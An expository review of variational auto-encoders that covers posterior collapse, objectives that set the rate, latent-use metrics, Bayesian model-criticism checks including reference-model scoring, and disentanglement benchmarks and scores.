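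Neural networks behaved in a broadly similar way. Lucas and colleagues trained models with 200 latent variables on MNIST and counted a variable as collapsed if its divergence from the prior was below 0.01 nats for at least 99% of the images. With σ² fixed at 10, 1, 0.1 and 0.01, the share of variables that collapsed was 90%, 27%, 3% and 0%. When the models learned σ² instead, 74% of the variables still collapsed if it started at 10, and 23% if it started at 0.01. The model with the best ELBO started at 1 and ended with 48% of its variables collapsed, so using more variables did not necessarily improve the fit.

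Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Posterior Collapse as a Phase Transition in Variational Autoencoders*, extended the noise argument to nonlinear networks. Their approximate criterion is that the whole latent space collapses when σ² exceeds the largest variance of the data along any direction. They trained networks on eight-dimensional normal data whose largest variance was 1, and the divergence from the prior fell to zero once σ² reached 1. Practitioners can compute this threshold before training, but it applies to decoders with normal noise, so it doesn't cover text. Individual latent variables can collapse at much lower noise.

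For text, He, Spokoyny and colleagues (2019), in *Lagging Inference Networks and Posterior Collapse in Variational Autoencoders*, point to the timing of training as a cause of posterior collapse. Training on the ELBO also penalizes any divergence between the encoder's output and the true posterior. At the start, z and x are nearly independent under both the encoder and the decoder. Raising the likelihood then leads the decoder to use z, which moves the true posterior away from the prior. If the encoder is slow to follow, the divergence grows, and training can shrink it by moving the true posterior back to the prior.

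He and colleagues observed this on artificial sequences with a single latent variable. They plotted the mean of the true posterior against the encoder's mean for 500 data points. The true posterior's means spread out while the encoder's stayed near zero, and later all the points returned to the origin.

Their remedy is to update the encoder many times before each update of the decoder. They do this until the mutual information stops rising, which usually took less than five passes through the data. On questions and answers from Yahoo, the ordinary variational auto-encoder had a rate of 0.0 and a negative log-likelihood of 329.0, while the new schedule gave 5.6 and 328.2. Since the objective had not changed, ordinary training had missed a better solution that used z. But the gain is small, and a plain LSTM language model did slightly better at 328.0, so the likelihoods alone give little reason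 to prefer the model with working latent variables.

Wang, Blei and Cunningham (2023), in *Posterior Collapse and Latent Variable Non-identifiability*, attribute posterior collapse to the model and the data. They prove that the posterior equals the prior if and only if every value of z gives the observed data the same likelihood, which they call latent variable non-identifiability. This is narrower than identifiability in the theorems on rotation, because it concerns one fixed setting of the decoder. The proof follows from Bayes' rule, since the posterior is the prior times the likelihood, normalized, and so equals the prior exactly when the likelihood doesn't depend on z.

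Their example is a model with a two-valued latent variable for the cluster and a very flexible decoder, fitted to 5,000 points from two well-separated clusters. One solution that maximizes the likelihood assigns one value to each cluster. Another makes both values produce the entire data set and has the same likelihood, so better optimization or inference would not favour the first.

They therefore build decoders that always send different values of z to different distributions. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, the share of latent variables in use rose from 0.1 to 1.0 and the log-likelihood improved from −258.8 to −242.3. But the design guarantees only that the posterior does not collapse exactly. In the test-score family, the decoder with a = 0.001 also sends each ability to a different distribution, yet a score carries only about 0.0000005 nats of information about ability.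 The method also takes more computation, and the theorem covers only the true posterior, so an encoder could still collapse even when the true posterior does not.

These accounts are compatible, and each has evidence from a different setting. Better training can help when the collapsed solution is worse than another one, but when the two are tied, the modeller has to change the objective or the decoder. *λ-VAE* (2026) still criticizes the usual remedies for changing the objective as a whole without a unified account of the causes.

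### Objectives that set the rate

The β-VAE multiplies the rate term of the ELBO by β, so it minimizes D + βR. In the test-score family, D = 1.419 − R for every member, so the objective becomes 1.419 + (β − 1)R. With β = 1.1 the best model has a rate of zero, while with β = 0.9 the objective keeps falling without limit as the rate grows. No value of β singles out a rate of 0.511. For real networks the trade-off between R and D is usually curved, so β can select points in between, as in the MNIST table. Where the trade-off is a straight line, selecting a particular rate requires a target for the rate itself, like the one in Alemi and colleagues' coin experiment. *On the Importance of the Kullback-Leibler Divergence Term in Variational Autoencoders* (2019) takes a similar approach for text, extending the β-VAE to control the size of the divergence term directly.

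People also set β above 1 in the hope of getting disentangled latent variables. Shi (2026) explains in *Soft-Constrained Optimization of Latent Space in Variational Autoencoders* that a strong penalty makes the latent variables more orderly but leaves some of them carrying no information. Shi's alternative adds a constraint that favors high entropy in each latent variable. On dSprites, this raised a total activity score by 43–62% over an ordinary variational auto-encoder and by at most 17% over a β-VAE.

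The free-bits method replaces the rate Rⱼ of each latent variable j in the objective with max(λ, Rⱼ), where the modeller chooses the threshold λ. Below the threshold, raising the rate lowers the distortion without increasing the rate term. In the test-score family with λ = 0.511, the objective falls as the rate rises from 0 to 0.511 and is flat from there on. The threshold therefore rules out the empty model but gives every model with a rate of at least 0.511 the same objective value.

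Lucas and colleagues mention reports that free bits make training less stable. They also found that the effect of annealing often doesn't last, since the posterior typically collapses again once training returns to the ordinary ELBO. Combining the two may work better. *Interpretable Sentence Representation with Variational Autoencoders and Attention* (2023) cites a comparison in which annealing with a threshold was the most effective of the fixes that needed little change to the model.

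InfoVAE starts from the identity R = I + KL( q(z) ‖ p(z) ). The ELBO of an ordinary variational auto-encoder penalizes both terms on the right, including the information I. As Alemi and colleagues describe it, InfoVAE removes the penalty on I and keeps a penalty on the divergence of the aggregated posterior q(z) from the prior p(z), so its objective favours as much information as possible. Computing q(z) requires the encoder's output for every data point, so training has to rely on an approximation from samples.

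### Measuring whether a latent variable is in use

The rate R is the easiest check because training already computes it. If R is near zero, z carries almost no information about the input, since the mutual information I can't exceed R. But a high rate doesn't show that z is informative. If an encoder returned N(3, 1) for every student, its output wouldn't depend on the score, yet its rate would be 4.5 nats under a N(0, 1) prior. All of that rate would come from the mismatch between the aggregated posterior and the prior.

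Real models can have a large mismatch of this kind. In the MNIST table, the model with β = 0.1 has a rate of 156 nats. The information can't exceed the entropy of the data, which is at most about 80 nats because another model's R + D was that low. So at least 76 nats of the rate are mismatch. This explains why the model reconstructs digits almost perfectly but generates poor ones, because new samples come from the prior, which puts most of its probability where the encoder rarely puts digits. He et al. found the same pattern with β = 0.2 on Omniglot, where the rate was 69.6 and the negative log-likelihood was 106.0, compared with 89.4 for the ordinary model.

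Estimating the information directly has a different problem. For a data set of N points, z can at most identify which point it came from, so its information about the data set is at most log N, or 11.0 nats for 60,000 images. An estimate reaches this limit as soon as the encoder keeps the images apart, and it stays there however much more detail z holds. Estimates from small batches can hit a lower limit. When He and colleagues lowered β from 0.8 to 0.2 on Omniglot, the rate rose from 10 to 70 while the estimated information stayed between 3.84 and 3.93. An estimator that compared each image with a batch of 50 could return at most log 50 = 3.91, which suggests that batch size limited the estimate.

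A popular alternative is to count active units. A latent variable is active if the variance of its encoder mean across the data exceeds 0.01. Burda and colleagues introduced the rule after noticing that the variances in their models fell into two widely separated groups. Removing the inactive variables changed the test log-likelihood by less than 0.06 nats.

The count of active variables does not measure how much information each one carries. In the test-score family, the encoder's mean is ax and the variance of that mean is a², so a variable becomes active at a = 0.1, where it carries only 0.005 nats.

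Clapham, Bonheme and Grzes (2026), in *Unifying Latent Collapse Metrics*, compared the active-units rule with a criterion based on the entropy of the encoder's mean. Across 180 models of four architectures, the two disagreed on fewer than 1% of the latent variables. They also found a weakness shared by the common criteria. After rescaling the collapsed variables to correct for their tiny variation, they could still decode several known factors from them, including the class label.

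Both findings can hold because the sampled latent value and the encoder's mean are different things. With a = 0.01, the sampled z carries only 0.00005 nats of information about the score, because the noise is much larger than the signal. But the mean is exactly 0.01x, so multiplying it by 100 recovers the score. A variable can therefore be useless to the decoder, which receives noisy samples, and still be informative to an analyst who reads the means. The effect was strongest in identifiable variational auto-encoders, whose prior depends on the label. The label could be predicted from nearly every collapsed variable in these models, while predictions from the collapsed variables of a comparable ordinary model were at chance.

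### Is the encoder at fault, or the model?

If an encoder returns the prior for every data point, either the true posterior equals the prior, or the true posterior is informative and the encoder has missed it. *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders* (Cremer, Li and Duvenaud, 2018) provides a way to tell which.

One test keeps the decoder fixed and replaces the encoder's output for one data point with a free mean and variance for each latent variable. These numbers start at the prior's values and are adjusted until the ELBO for that data point stops improving. The improvement over the encoder's ELBO is the amortization gap, which is the ELBO lost by using one network for all the data. The remaining distance to log p(x) is the approximation gap, which is the ELBO lost by requiring a normal distribution without correlations.

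The bad test-score encoder returns N(0, 1) for every student. With the original decoder (a = 0.8), the adjustment moves this output to the true posterior and raises the ELBO to the exact log-likelihood, so the encoder was the only problem. With the collapsed decoder (a = 0), the adjustment changes nothing because the output already matches the true posterior and the ELBO is already exact, so z carries no information about the scores.

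If the adjustment changes nothing but the ELBO is well below log p(x), the collapse may come from the restricted form of the encoder's distribution, or the adjustment may have got stuck. This check needs an estimate of log p(x) that doesn't depend on the encoder. Cremer and colleagues estimated it with both annealed importance sampling, which moves samples from the prior towards the true posterior in many small steps, and the importance-weighted bound, and took the higher value.

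In their trained models, the amortization gap, which comes from the encoder, was often larger than the approximation gap. The approximation and amortization gaps were 1.43 and 1.34 nats on MNIST, 3.06 and 4.22 on Fashion-MNIST, and 14.75 and 37.47 on a simplified CIFAR-10. A larger encoder reduced the amortization gap on Fashion-MNIST to 3.09. On the simplified CIFAR-10, training with a more flexible distribution reduced the approximation gap to 1.60 but left an amortization gap of 42.12. Kim and colleagues suggest refining the encoder's output separately for each data point when amortization is the problem, as some training methods already do.

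The decoder also adapts to whatever encoder it trains with. On MNIST, Cremer and colleagues took the model they had trained with the flexible distribution and fitted the best uncorrelated normal distribution for each image. The ELBO was −113.5, compared with −91.2 for the model trained with normal distributions. The shape of the true posterior therefore depends partly on the encoder used in training, so the test result applies only to that trained encoder and decoder and can't establish what is possible with the same data.

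### Why a high rate is not enough

A latent variable needs a rate well above zero to be useful, but the rate doesn't measure usefulness. The rate also includes the mismatch between the aggregated posterior and the prior, and the information stored may be about the wrong things. Naming one of ten digits takes at most log 10 = 2.3 nats, so nearly all of what the β = 0.1 model stores must concern the exact pixels. Someone who wants to know which digit is in the picture might prefer the model with a rate of 6.2.

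Latent variables can contain the right information in a form that is hard to use. For example, we could cut the prior of the test-score model into 1,000 slices of equal probability, shuffle the slices, and have the decoder undo the shuffle before it computes the score. The prior would still be N(0, 1), the distribution of scores would be unchanged, and with exact posteriors the rate would still be 0.511. But two students with almost the same z might have very different abilities, and a straight-line fit of ability to z would show almost no relationship.

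An encoder with normal outputs couldn't represent such a code, so ordinary training is unlikely to produce anything this extreme. Such an encoder can represent the 45-degree rotation of the two-test model, where the total rate is 1.022 nats whether the latent variables are arithmetic and reading ability or two equal mixtures of them.

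## Do the model's inferences show the structure the practitioner expects?

To check what information the latent variables hold, a practitioner first has to state what those variables should capture. Statisticians have long judged Bayesian models in a similar way, by asking whether a model accurately captures the features of the data that matter to its user. The checks for variational auto-encoders grew out of that work.

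### Posterior predictive checks

The joint distribution of an observed data set y and all the model's unknowns θ factors as p(y, θ) = p(θ|y) p(y). Box (1980), in *Sampling and Bayes' Inference in Scientific Modelling and Robustness*, used the posterior p(θ|y) to estimate the unknowns and the predictive distribution p(y) to criticize the model. Bailey and Box (1980), in *Some Aspects of Model Estimation and Model Criticism*, stressed that inferences from the posterior are appropriate only after checks on the predictive distribution have failed to discredit the model.

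The usual recipe today is the posterior predictive check. Rubin defined it formally in 1984, and Gelman, Meng and Stern (1996), in *Posterior Predictive Assessment of Model Fitness via Realized Discrepancies*, extended it. It has four steps:

1. Choose a statistic T, a number that measures something the user cares about, such as the highest score in a class.
2. Draw a value of θ from the posterior.
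3. Use that θ to simulate a data set like the observed one.
4. Compute T for the simulated data and for the real data.

After many rounds, the analyst computes the posterior predictive p-value, which is the share of simulated data sets whose T is at least as large as the T of the real data. If it is close to 0 or 1, the model rarely produces data with a T like that of the real data. The 1996 extension lets T depend on θ as well as the data.

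Gelman and colleagues give an example using deaths among people aged 35 to 64 who held a certain insurance policy. Their model assumed that the death rate rises with age, and rises faster at higher ages. T was the sum of the squared gaps between actual and expected deaths, each divided by its variance. Only 6.3% of the simulated data sets had a larger T than the real one, which gives a p-value of 0.063. A plot of simulated and real death rates also showed that the misfit was worst at the later ages, which the p-value alone couldn't reveal. They recommend such plots whenever feasible. They want the check to measure how far a model departs from the data, rather than whether the model is true.

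In the usual interpretation, given in *The Posterior Predictive Null* (2021), the data are consistent with a model that passes, and a model that fails probably can't generate data like those observed. But the check uses the data twice, once to find the posterior and once to compute T. *Model Criticism in Latent Space* (Seth, Murray and Williams, 2017) explains that the p-values are then not spread evenly between 0 and 1 even when the model is right, so a value of 0.05 doesn't have its ordinary meaning. One remedy is to compute T on data not used for fitting. *Holdout Predictive Checks for Bayesian Model Criticism* (Moran, Blei and Ranganath, 2024) presents a method of this kind.

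However, a statistic of the data alone can't distinguish between the models in the test-score family, because it has the same distribution under all of them.

### Checks in the latent space

Seth and colleagues move the comparison to the latent variables. Drawing z from the prior and then x from the decoder gives the same joint distribution as drawing x from the model's marginal and then z from the posterior. So if the real data follow that marginal, and the analyst draws one z from the posterior of each data point, the pooled draws follow the prior. If those draws don't, some assumption of the model is wrong.

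Suppose the scores in the test-score example have a variance of 1.5, but the analyst uses the model with a = 0.8, which implies a variance of 1. The posterior for a score x is N(0.8x, 0.36), so the pooled draws have variance 0.64 × 1.5 + 0.36 = 1.32. With enough students, the analyst would notice the difference from the prior's variance of 1.

The check gets weaker as the latent variable carries less information. The pooled variance is 1.005 with a = 0.1 and exactly 1 with a = 0, so the model with the empty latent variable passes even though it fits the scores badly. Seth and colleagues also check the decoder, by testing whether the observed x looks like a draw from p(x|z) for the sampled z. This second check would expose the misfit, because the empty model's decoder has variance 1 and the scores have variance 1.5. But if the scores follow N(0, 1), the empty model passes both checks, and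 so does the rotated version of the two-test model.

The check is more useful for finding which assumption to change. Seth and colleagues fitted a model with 16 latent variables to 50,000 small patches of greyscale photographs. With a normal prior, the sampled latent values clustered more tightly around zero than the prior implied, and the spread of one latent variable depended on the value of another, although the prior made them independent. A prior with heavier tails had similar faults. They then tried a mixture of eight normal distributions in which all the latent variables of a patch share the same random scale. This removed most of the mismatch and brought the simulated pixel values closer to the real ones, although a formal test still rejected the model.

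They fitted a model that switches between three regimes to the recorded movements of six honey bees. The regimes should correspond to left turns, right turns and the waggle of the bee's dance. On the first bee's recording, a check of the correlations in the residuals didn't reject the model, yet its regimes matched the bee's known behaviour rather poorly.

In a variational auto-encoder, the latent values normally come from the encoder, so the check compares the aggregated posterior with the prior. Either the encoder or the model can cause a mismatch. A match is also weak evidence, since the bad test-score encoder passes the check perfectly.

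### Scoring samples with a reference model

Barkhof and Aziz combine the two approaches and add a test of whether latent values carry a particular kind of structure from the input to the output. The practitioner first picks a reference model, a simple Bayesian model with the structure that the variational auto-encoder should capture. For handwritten digits, Barkhof and Aziz use a mixture of ten clusters, one for each digit. A model this simple would generate poor digits, but it only has to score images it did not generate.

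The next step is to fit the reference model to the training data D. The score of a new data point x is its log posterior predictive density:

T(x) = log ∫ Σ_c p(x|φ, c) p(φ, c|D) dφ.

Here c is the cluster of the new data point, and φ is the set of parameters that all data points share, such as the probability of ink at each pixel for each digit. An image has a high T if it is probable under the structure the reference model learned from the training data.

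The conditional score concerns a reconstruction x̃, which the variational auto-encoder makes by encoding a real data point x, called the seed, and decoding the result. The reference model's posterior now takes in the seed as well:

T(x̃|x) = log ∫ Σ_c p(x̃|φ, c) p(φ, c|D, x) dφ.

In this formula, c is the seed's cluster, so the score is high only if the reconstruction also fits that cluster.

For example, suppose a reconstruction looks like a 3, with a log-probability of −100 under the cluster for 3s and −200 under each of the other nine. If the clusters are equally common, T(x̃) is log(0.1 × e⁻¹⁰⁰) = −102.3, whatever the seed was. T(x̃|x) is −100 if the seed was clearly a 3 and −200 if it was clearly an 8. A model whose latent variables don't preserve the seed's digit can therefore have high unconditional scores and very low conditional ones.

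Barkhof and Aziz compare each set of scores with a control group, and add a comparison in the latent space:

| Samples from the variational auto-encoder | Measurement | Control group | What a mismatch indicates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh samples: z from the prior, then x̂ from the decoder | T(x̂) | T(x) for real data | p(x) doesn't fit the data |
| Reconstructions: real x, then z from the encoder, then x̃ from the decoder | T(x̃) | T(x) for real data | encoder and decoder don't describe the same joint distribution |
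| The same reconstructions, scored with their seeds | T(x̃\|x) | T(x′\|x) for real data x′ and a real seed x | the latent variables don't carry the structure in the reference model |
| Latent values from the encoder, over held-out data | z itself | draws from the prior | the aggregated posterior differs from the prior |

For the third row, they don't specify how to pair x′ with x. If x′ were a random sentence from the data, a model that ignored its seeds would match the control, because its reconstructions would be random sentences too. But in their experiments, models with almost no information in z did badly on the conditional score, even though they reproduced the overall spread of sentence lengths. So the control data must have been related to their seeds, and may have been the seeds themselves.

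### Measuring the distance from the control group

The scores of a group often have several humps, so comparing averages would miss a lot. Barkhof and Aziz instead fit one Bayesian mixture model to the scores of all the groups together. If y is the negative of a score, its density in group g is

f(y|g) = Σ_k π_{g,k} N₊(y|μ_k, σ_k²),

where N₊ is a normal distribution cut off at zero. All groups share the same components, with the same means and variances, and differ only in the weights π. The mixtures had seven components for the digit scores and five for the text scores.

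There is no exact formula for the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two mixtures. Because the components are shared, though, the weights alone give an upper bound on the divergence between the control group c and a model's group m:

KL( f_c ‖ f_m ) ≤ Σ_k π_{c,k} log( π_{c,k} / π_{m,k} ).

If an observer could see which component produced each score, the divergence would equal the right-hand side, because the groups differ only in how often they use each component. Hiding the component cannot make the groups easier to tell apart, so the bound holds. With two components, control weights of 0.5 and 0.5, and model weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the bound is 0.223 nats. Barkhof and Aziz average the bound over the posterior of the weights and plot the whole distribution to show the uncertainty.

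The bound can overstate the divergence. If the two components in this example were identical, the true divergence would be zero, but the bound would still be 0.223. The divergence also penalizes bad samples only lightly because of its direction. If half of a model's samples were garbage and the other half had the same scores as real data, every weight in the control group would be at most twice the model's, so the divergence could not exceed log 2 = 0.69 nats. Losing a common type of real data would increase the divergence far more.

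Barkhof and Aziz chose a divergence over a p-value because most models are imperfect in some respect, and a sensitive enough test will reject them. A divergence lets the practitioner rank models and see each one's trade-offs.

### What 89 models showed

They trained 66 models on MNIST and 23 on sentences from the Penn Treebank. The training objectives were the β-VAE, InfoVAE and free bits, each with a range of settings. On MNIST, half the models had a plain decoder, which treats pixels as independent given z, and half had a PixelCNN++ decoder, which predicts each pixel from z and the earlier pixels. The text models used a transformer decoder, which predicts each word from z and the earlier words.

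Their full results include these models, with all figures in nats:

| Data | Decoder | Objective | Estimated log-likelihood | ELBO | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | PixelCNN++ | free bits, threshold 8 | −78.865 | −80.663 | 9.761 |
| MNIST | PixelCNN++ | β = 10 | −79.335 | −80.604 | 0.000 |
| MNIST | PixelCNN++ | β = 0.75 | −79.370 | −80.819 | 8.785 |
| MNIST | plain | β = 1 | −89.767 | −93.170 | 20.516 |
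| Penn Treebank | transformer | InfoVAE, rate weight 1, mismatch weight 100 | −86.616 | −90.574 | 0.004 |
| Penn Treebank | transformer | β = 1 | −93.939 | −89.989 | 0.006 |
| Penn Treebank | transformer | free bits, threshold 64 | −120.653 | −125.793 | 60.116 |

The second and third models differ by 0.035 nats in log-likelihood, but the second stores nothing in its latent variable and the third stores almost 9 nats. The plain decoder fits about 10 nats worse than either and stores more than 20 nats. Someone who chose by log-likelihood would discard it without learning whether the information it stores is useful.

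The table also gives a reason to distrust small differences in log-likelihood. If a model ignores z, its log-likelihood and its ELBO should be equal. Nine of the text models nearly ignored z, with rates below 0.03 nats. Their ELBOs all lie between −90.0 and −90.6, but their estimated log-likelihoods range from −86.6 to −93.9. The estimate for β = 1 is below the model's ELBO, which is impossible for an exact log-likelihood on the same data. The text estimates must therefore have errors of several nats, and similar discrepancies on MNIST exceed one nat. Barkhof and Aziz report that the ranking by log-likelihood doesn't generally match the ranking by their scores, but part of that disagreement may be noise in the log-likelihoods.

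They scored the MNIST models with the ten-cluster mixture. Models with low rates had conditional scores far from the control group's, as we would expect if their latent variables did not encode the digit. Higher rates brought the conditional scores closer to the control group's but often moved the scores of fresh samples and reconstructions further away. The models whose scores were distributed most like the real ones had log-likelihoods of about −90, roughly 11 nats below the best.

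The text experiments used two reference models. The first describes only sentence length, as a mixture of Poisson distributions. Most of the generative models did badly on its conditional score, and only those with high rates seemed to encode length to some extent.

The second reference model was latent Dirichlet allocation, a topic model that treats each text as a blend of topics and each topic as a distribution over words. With this model, a higher rate worsened all three scores, including the conditional score. Someone who had tested only on digits might have concluded that a higher rate makes latent variables more useful.

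The topic result has a less interesting explanation, though. Barkhof and Aziz chose ten topics for the reference model using automatic measures, without asking readers whether the topics made sense. The top words of four of them are about stocks, shares or bonds. A single sentence often gives little evidence about which of these topics it belongs to, and then the conditional score hardly depends on the seed and mostly measures whether the reconstruction's words are typical of the corpus. The models with high rates also fit the text much worse, with a log-likelihood of −120.7 at a rate of 60, so their reconstructions may have scored badly because the sentences were poor. The experiment can't separate this from a loss of topic information.

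Training an InfoVAE with a large enough weight on the mismatch between the aggregated posterior and the prior reduced that mismatch but had no consistent effect on the scores of images or sentences.

### Would a model that copies its input pass?

A copying model, whose encoder stores each image exactly and whose decoder returns it, passes the two checks on reconstructions. Every reconstruction equals its seed, so T(x̃) has exactly the same distribution as T(x) for the seeds. The conditional score is T(x|x), which would match the control exactly if the control images are the seeds themselves, and probably closely if they are other images of the same digit.

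A copier can still fail the other two checks. If its stored codes don't follow the prior, the mismatch shows up in the latent-space check, and fresh samples are likely to look wrong because they come from codes that the encoder never produces. The closest model to a copier in the experiments was trained with β = 0, which removes the penalty on the rate. With a PixelCNN++ decoder, it had a rate of 175 nats and a log-likelihood of −237, which is poor enough to reject it on fit alone.

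But a copier could pass all four checks without its code becoming any easier to use. It would pass if its prior were a second model that generated the codes perfectly, as latent diffusion aims to do. The result would be correct in that the code contains the digit, but the code also contains everything else about the image, so someone who wants the digit would have to extract it.

The method treats the variational auto-encoder only as a source of samples. Barkhof and Aziz consider this an advantage, because the same checks could apply to other kinds of generator. For the same reason, the checks can't detect entangled latent variables. If we rotate the latent space under a standard normal prior, and change the encoder and decoder to match, all four checks give the same result. The conditional score shows that information about the digit passes through z, but a practitioner who needs to read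 the digit from one particular variable needs a different test.

### How far the verdict depends on the reference model

For fresh samples, a failure is informative even if the reference model is bad, because a generator that matched the data distribution exactly would give the two groups the same distribution of T for any choice of T. A pass is much weaker evidence, because T reduces a whole image or sentence to one number, and very different samples can have the same value. Suppose the reference model describes sentence length with a single Poisson distribution of mean 20. A 15-word sentence then scores −2.96 and a 25-word sentence scores −3.11. With scores this close, it would be hard to detect a generator that wrote 25 words wherever people write 15, even though the scores measure only sentence length.

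A generator can match the data perfectly and still fail on the conditional score, because its latent variables are empty or carry some other structure. Whether that failure matters depends on whether the practitioner wanted the structure in the reference model. A variational auto-encoder that stored only the slant of each digit would fail the digit test, although another user might want the slant.

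For the digit model, Barkhof and Aziz labelled the training images with a k-nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each image the most common label among the labelled images most similar to it. The labels were 96.6% accurate, so 3.4% of the images went into the wrong cluster. The direct effect is small. If a pixel has ink in every true 4, and at most 3.4% of the images in that cluster are other digits, the estimated probability of ink is at least about 0.966, and an image with ink there loses at most 0.035 nats for that pixel. All the groups also share the same reference model, so part of the error affects the control group equally.

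A more serious problem is that the reference model can assign the seed to the wrong digit. It infers the seed's cluster from its own ten average pictures rather than from the classifier, and it assumes that pixels are independent given the digit. If a badly written 4 is closer to the average 9, the reference model puts the seed among the 9s. A variational auto-encoder that turned it into a clear 4 would then get a low conditional score, and one that turned it into a clear 9 would get a high score. The test measures whether the reference model assigns the seed and the reconstruction to the same cluster, which can differ from whether they show the same digit.

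The need for labels also limits where this version of the method is useful. The classifier needs some digits with known labels, and a practitioner who has those could compare the latent variables with the labels directly. The sentence-length and topic models need no labels, so they are closer to the situation where someone hopes to discover hidden factors.

### A separate critic for generated text

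*Model Criticism for Long-Form Text Generation* (Deng, Kuleshov and Rush, 2022) cites Barkhof and Aziz and applies the idea to language models that have no latent variables. A critic serves as the reference model. It infers hidden states z from a text, such as the type of each section of an article, and the score is the average of −log p(z) under the critic's prior over those states. Barkhof and Aziz's score depends on the probability of the whole image or sentence, while this one depends only on how plausible the sequence of hidden states is, so the wording affects it only through the inferred states.

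The first test used artificial data with known hidden states. Each sequence had 50 hidden states, and each state produced a short run of symbols. A transformer predicted the next symbol nearly as well as the true process, with a perplexity of 2.28 against 1.99 (perplexity measures prediction error, and lower is better). Perplexity on the hidden states was about 65 for the transformer's samples and 44 for the original data, while a simpler model with the right structure reached 47. The transformer had therefore not learned how the hidden states follow one another, even though it predicted the next symbol well.

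The same pattern appeared in real articles. Deng and colleagues trained two small language models on medical papers, other scientific papers and Wikipedia articles, with or without the section titles. On the scientific papers, removing the titles raised the word-level perplexity of GPT-2 small only from 13.94 to 14.13, but raised the perplexity of its sequence of sections from 6.72 to 9.52, compared with 3.87 for real articles. Increasing the size of GPT-2 from 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters improved word prediction but left the section perplexity about the same. These models were small even in 2022, and Deng and colleagues leave open whether much larger ones would have the same problem.

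On the Wikipedia articles, one model's section score was 4.67, better than the 4.80 of real articles (lower is better). A model can get such a score by sticking to the most common sequences, because the score improves when states are more probable and includes no penalty for missing variety. Barkhof and Aziz avoid this error by comparing the whole distribution of scores with the control group's, so samples that are too typical also count as a mismatch.

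Deng and colleagues also compared their score with human judgments. Annotators judged whether the sections of medical articles were in a sensible order. Articles from GPT-2 trained without titles scored 0.71, and those from the version trained with titles scored 0.88, close to the 0.87 of real articles. The section scores ranked the two versions the same way. MAUVE, an automatic measure that compares a large language model's internal representations of real and generated text, rated them almost equal, with the worse version slightly ahead. The comparison covers only four model versions and one kind of article, but it does test whether the critic's scores agree with readers' judgments. Barkhof and Aziz report no comparable test of whether the models their method favors are more useful to people.

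## How are latent variables scored when the true factors are known?

To find out which latent variable captures which factor, we need data whose true factors are known. Photographs rarely come with this information, so researchers usually generate images with a program and save the settings used for each one.

### Data sets with recorded factors

dSprites contains small black-and-white pictures of flat shapes. Kim and Mnih (2018), in *Disentangling by Factorising*, list its factors as three shapes, six sizes, 40 orientations, 32 horizontal positions and 32 vertical positions. These numbers multiply to 737,280, which is the number of images, so every combination appears exactly once. Shapes3D has 480,000 colour pictures of an object in a simple scene. They cover every combination of four shapes, eight sizes, 15 orientations and ten colours each for the floor, the wall and the object. Because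 both sets are complete, the factors are independent of one another, and a researcher can draw 64 random pictures that all have the same size. Some of the scores below need such groups.

In *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), Locatello, Bauer and colleagues trained models on both sets and on MPI3D, a set of real images of a robotic arm. The objects in MPI3D are small, and their shapes were sometimes hard to make out in the models' reconstructions. Locatello and colleagues also made three harder versions of dSprites by giving the shape a random colour, adding noise to the background, or filling the background with patches of Edvard Munch's painting *The Scream*. These additions vary between images but don't count as factors. In the version with the painting, the models failed to capture the shape.

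*CausalVerse* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2025) provides simulations in which factors can depend on each other, as they often do in the real world. It contains about 200,000 images and more than 300 million video frames from 24 scenes, which show people in rooms, physical processes, robots at work and traffic. Each scene has between 3 and about 100 variables. In the physical scenes, the simulator draws some variables, such as an object's mass, at random and derives the others from physical laws.

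Users can also change the simulator to meet the assumptions of a particular identifiability theorem. For example, the Sufficient Change method needs at least 2n + 1 viewpoints, where n is the number of latent variables that differ between views, but the standard data have only four. Chen, Deng and colleagues therefore generated 40,040 new images of a cylinder compressing a spring, with enough viewpoints, and the method recovered the variables clearly better. This lets researchers tell whether a method did poorly because it is flawed or because the data didn't meet its assumptions.

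Simulated pictures lack the noise of real sensors, as Chen, Deng and colleagues acknowledge. In *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025) used a real optical experiment with known inputs. They built it to satisfy the core assumptions of the methods they tested, but every method still failed to recover the inputs. Good scores on simulated pictures are therefore weak evidence that a method will work on data from real instruments.

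### Modularity, compactness and explicitness

Latent variables can match the factors in several respects, and most scores measure only one or two of them. Ridgeway and Mozer (2018), in *Learning Deep Disentangled Embeddings with the F-Statistic Loss*, use these names:

- Modularity means that each latent variable follows at most one factor.
- Compactness means that each factor sits in only one latent variable.
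- Explicitness means that someone can read the factors out of the latent variables, in some versions with a simple formula.

Eastwood and Williams had called nearly the same properties disentanglement, completeness and informativeness, and many papers use those words.

A model that stores an object's orientation as a sine and a cosine is modular, since each of the two variables follows only orientation, but it is not compact, since it uses two variables for one factor. If one latent variable instead stores the shape in its whole-number part and the size in its decimals, the model is compact because each factor is stored in one variable, but it is not modular because that variable follows both factors.

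Ridgeway and Mozer argue that a disentangled representation should be modular and explicit but need not be compact, partly because forcing compactness can make it less useful. The orientation example supports them, because a single number for an angle has to jump somewhere, as it does between 359 and 0 degrees, while the angle's sine and cosine change smoothly.

### Scores that hold one factor fixed

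The oldest of the common scores is the β-VAE classifier, which Higgins and colleagues proposed. The idea is that if a group of pictures all have the same size, the latent variable for size should be the same in all of them. Locatello and colleagues compute it as follows:

1. Pick a factor and a value for it at random.
2. Draw two batches of 64 pictures with that value, letting all other factors vary.
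3. Encode the pictures, pair them up across the batches, and average the absolute differences |z − z′| over the 64 pairs. This gives one number per latent variable.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times and train a linear classifier to name the fixed factor from these numbers.

The score is the classifier's accuracy on 5,000 new cases. Kim and Mnih found a β-VAE that ignored orientation and still scored 100%, because the classifier can recognize the last factor by the absence of any near-zero number. Their replacement, the FactorVAE classifier, uses one batch with a fixed factor. It divides each latent variable's variance in the batch by its variance over the whole data set, and records only which variable has the smallest result:

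argmin_j Var(z_j | factor k fixed) / Var(z_j).

A majority vote assigns each latent variable to the factor for which it most often had the smallest normalized variance, and the score is the accuracy of that assignment. On dSprites, the best mean score of a β-VAE was about 0.73. Kim and Mnih's own method, which penalizes dependence between the latent variables, scored about 0.82.

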